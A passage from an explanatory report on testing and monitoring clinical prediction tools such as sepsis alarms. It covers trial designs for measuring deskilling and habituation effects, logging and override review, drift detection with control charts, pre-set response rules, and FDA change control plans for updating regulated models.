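| Get it for the first time this week | 80% |
| Have had it every week | 76% |
| Had it for nine weeks, then lost it this week | 66% |

- The global effect compares doctors who have always had the tool with those who never had it: 76 − 70 = +6 points.
- The immediate effect is the gain on first use: 80 − 70 = +10 points.
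- The habituation effect is the change due to repeated use: 76 − 80 = −4 points.
- The skilling effect compares doctors who have just lost the tool with those who never had it: 66 − 70 = −4 points.

An ordinary trial would show a gain of six points but miss both the fading benefit and the loss of unaided skill. The negative habituation effect could occur because doctors trust the tool too much or because they ignore it, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find the cause.

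They propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four effects. Some doctors always have the tool, some never do, some start using it at randomly chosen times, and some start with it and lose it at randomly chosen times. Every comparison is between doctors in the same week, so a change in the patients or the season affects both groups. The Polish and Norwegian studies were not protected against such changes.

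Randomising individual decisions, as the Copenhagen trial did with emergency calls, can bias the estimate of the global effect because of contamination between calls with and without alerts. Wang and Baiocchi's proposed design avoids this but needs more doctors to estimate the effect equally well. It also assumes that doctors don't influence one another, which is unlikely on a ward where they discuss patients. Wang and Baiocchi limit the design to tools that give a single recommendation and stay unchanged during the trial, which excludes many LLMs.

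### What to log and when to stop

For every prediction, a hospital should log the time, the model version, the inputs, the score, whether anyone saw an alert, what that person did and what happened to the patient. Without the version number, it can't tell whether a change in accuracy came from an update. It also needs to log the predictions that triggered no alert, because otherwise it can't study missed cases.

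Someone other than the clinician involved should review a random sample of overrides. The same reviewer should also examine some accepted alarms and some septic patients whom the tool missed, because reviewing only overrides would never reveal bad advice that staff followed. Staff also need a simple way to report incidents, such as an alert in the wrong patient's record, and a named person should have to respond to those reports.

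Outcome data often accumulate too slowly to serve as the only warning. A hospital with 10 septic patients a month would need about eight months of data to have a good chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 67%. Checking more often increases the risk of false warnings. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false warning, the chance of at least one in a year is 46% (1 − 0.95^12). Feng and colleagues instead use a control chart, which adds up a model's shortfalls over time and gives a warning when the total passes a preset limit. In their simulations, they set the limit so that a sound model would have a 10% chance of a false warning over 4,000 time points, each with one new patient.

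Missing data and alarm counts give faster warnings. The hospital should decide in advance what will make it act, because after a problem appears, managers who chose the tool may be tempted to explain it away. A set of rules for a sepsis alarm might look like this:

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Twice as many blood results as usual are missing | Technical staff check the data feed the same day |
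| The number of alarms doubles in a week | A senior clinician reviews 30 of them |
| Staff override more than 90% of alarms in a month | Reviewers check a sample and reconsider the threshold |
| A new version catches less than 75% of septic patients in the test set | The hospital keeps the old version |
| An alarm may have contributed to a death | The hospital pauses the alarms until it has investigated |

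These numbers are only examples, and each hospital would have to set its own. The hospital also needs a plan for caring for patients while the alarms are off. Pausing the alarms could be dangerous too if staff have lost some of their skill at working without the tool, so they should practise without it from time to time.

*AEGIS* demonstrates automated rules of this kind on a sepsis model. After each update, its software tests the new version on the same 4,067 patients. It rejects a version with a sensitivity below 65%, and flags it for clinical review if sensitivity is below 66% or specificity is below 60%. The two sensitivity thresholds are only one percentage point apart, which would be three people if 300 of the test patients had sepsis. A fixed test set can reveal only changes in the model, so the hospital also has to monitor live data to detect changes in its patients.

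### Updating a regulated tool

A developer that significantly changes a medical device normally needs a new FDA review. Congress created an alternative in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The developer describes future updates in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can release those updates without applying again.

In the plan, the developer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. For a sepsis alarm, the developer might plan to retrain the model every year on recent patients and release the new version only if sensitivity is at least 80% and specificity at least 90%. If the new version misses either target, the developer can't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan, such as using the alarm for children when the FDA has cleared it only for adults,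 may need a new application.

Such plans let developers correct drift sooner, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that updating without a fresh review could leave the bias from retraining undetected. If both the training and test patients received treatment because of the old alarm, a retrained model may pass every test in the plan and still underestimate the risk of patients who need treatment. The developer of a tool that changes treatment should therefore explain in the plan how they will deal with this bias, for example by testing updates on a holdout set.

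A change control plan also doesn't ensure that each hospital monitors the tool. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that US and European regulators encourage monitoring but don't specify how to detect drift, and that many health systems lack the equipment and expertise to monitor routinely. Even with a national database, Kolla and colleagues published their results more than four years after the last outcomes they measured. A small hospital that buys a sepsis alarm may have nobody assigned to monitor it.
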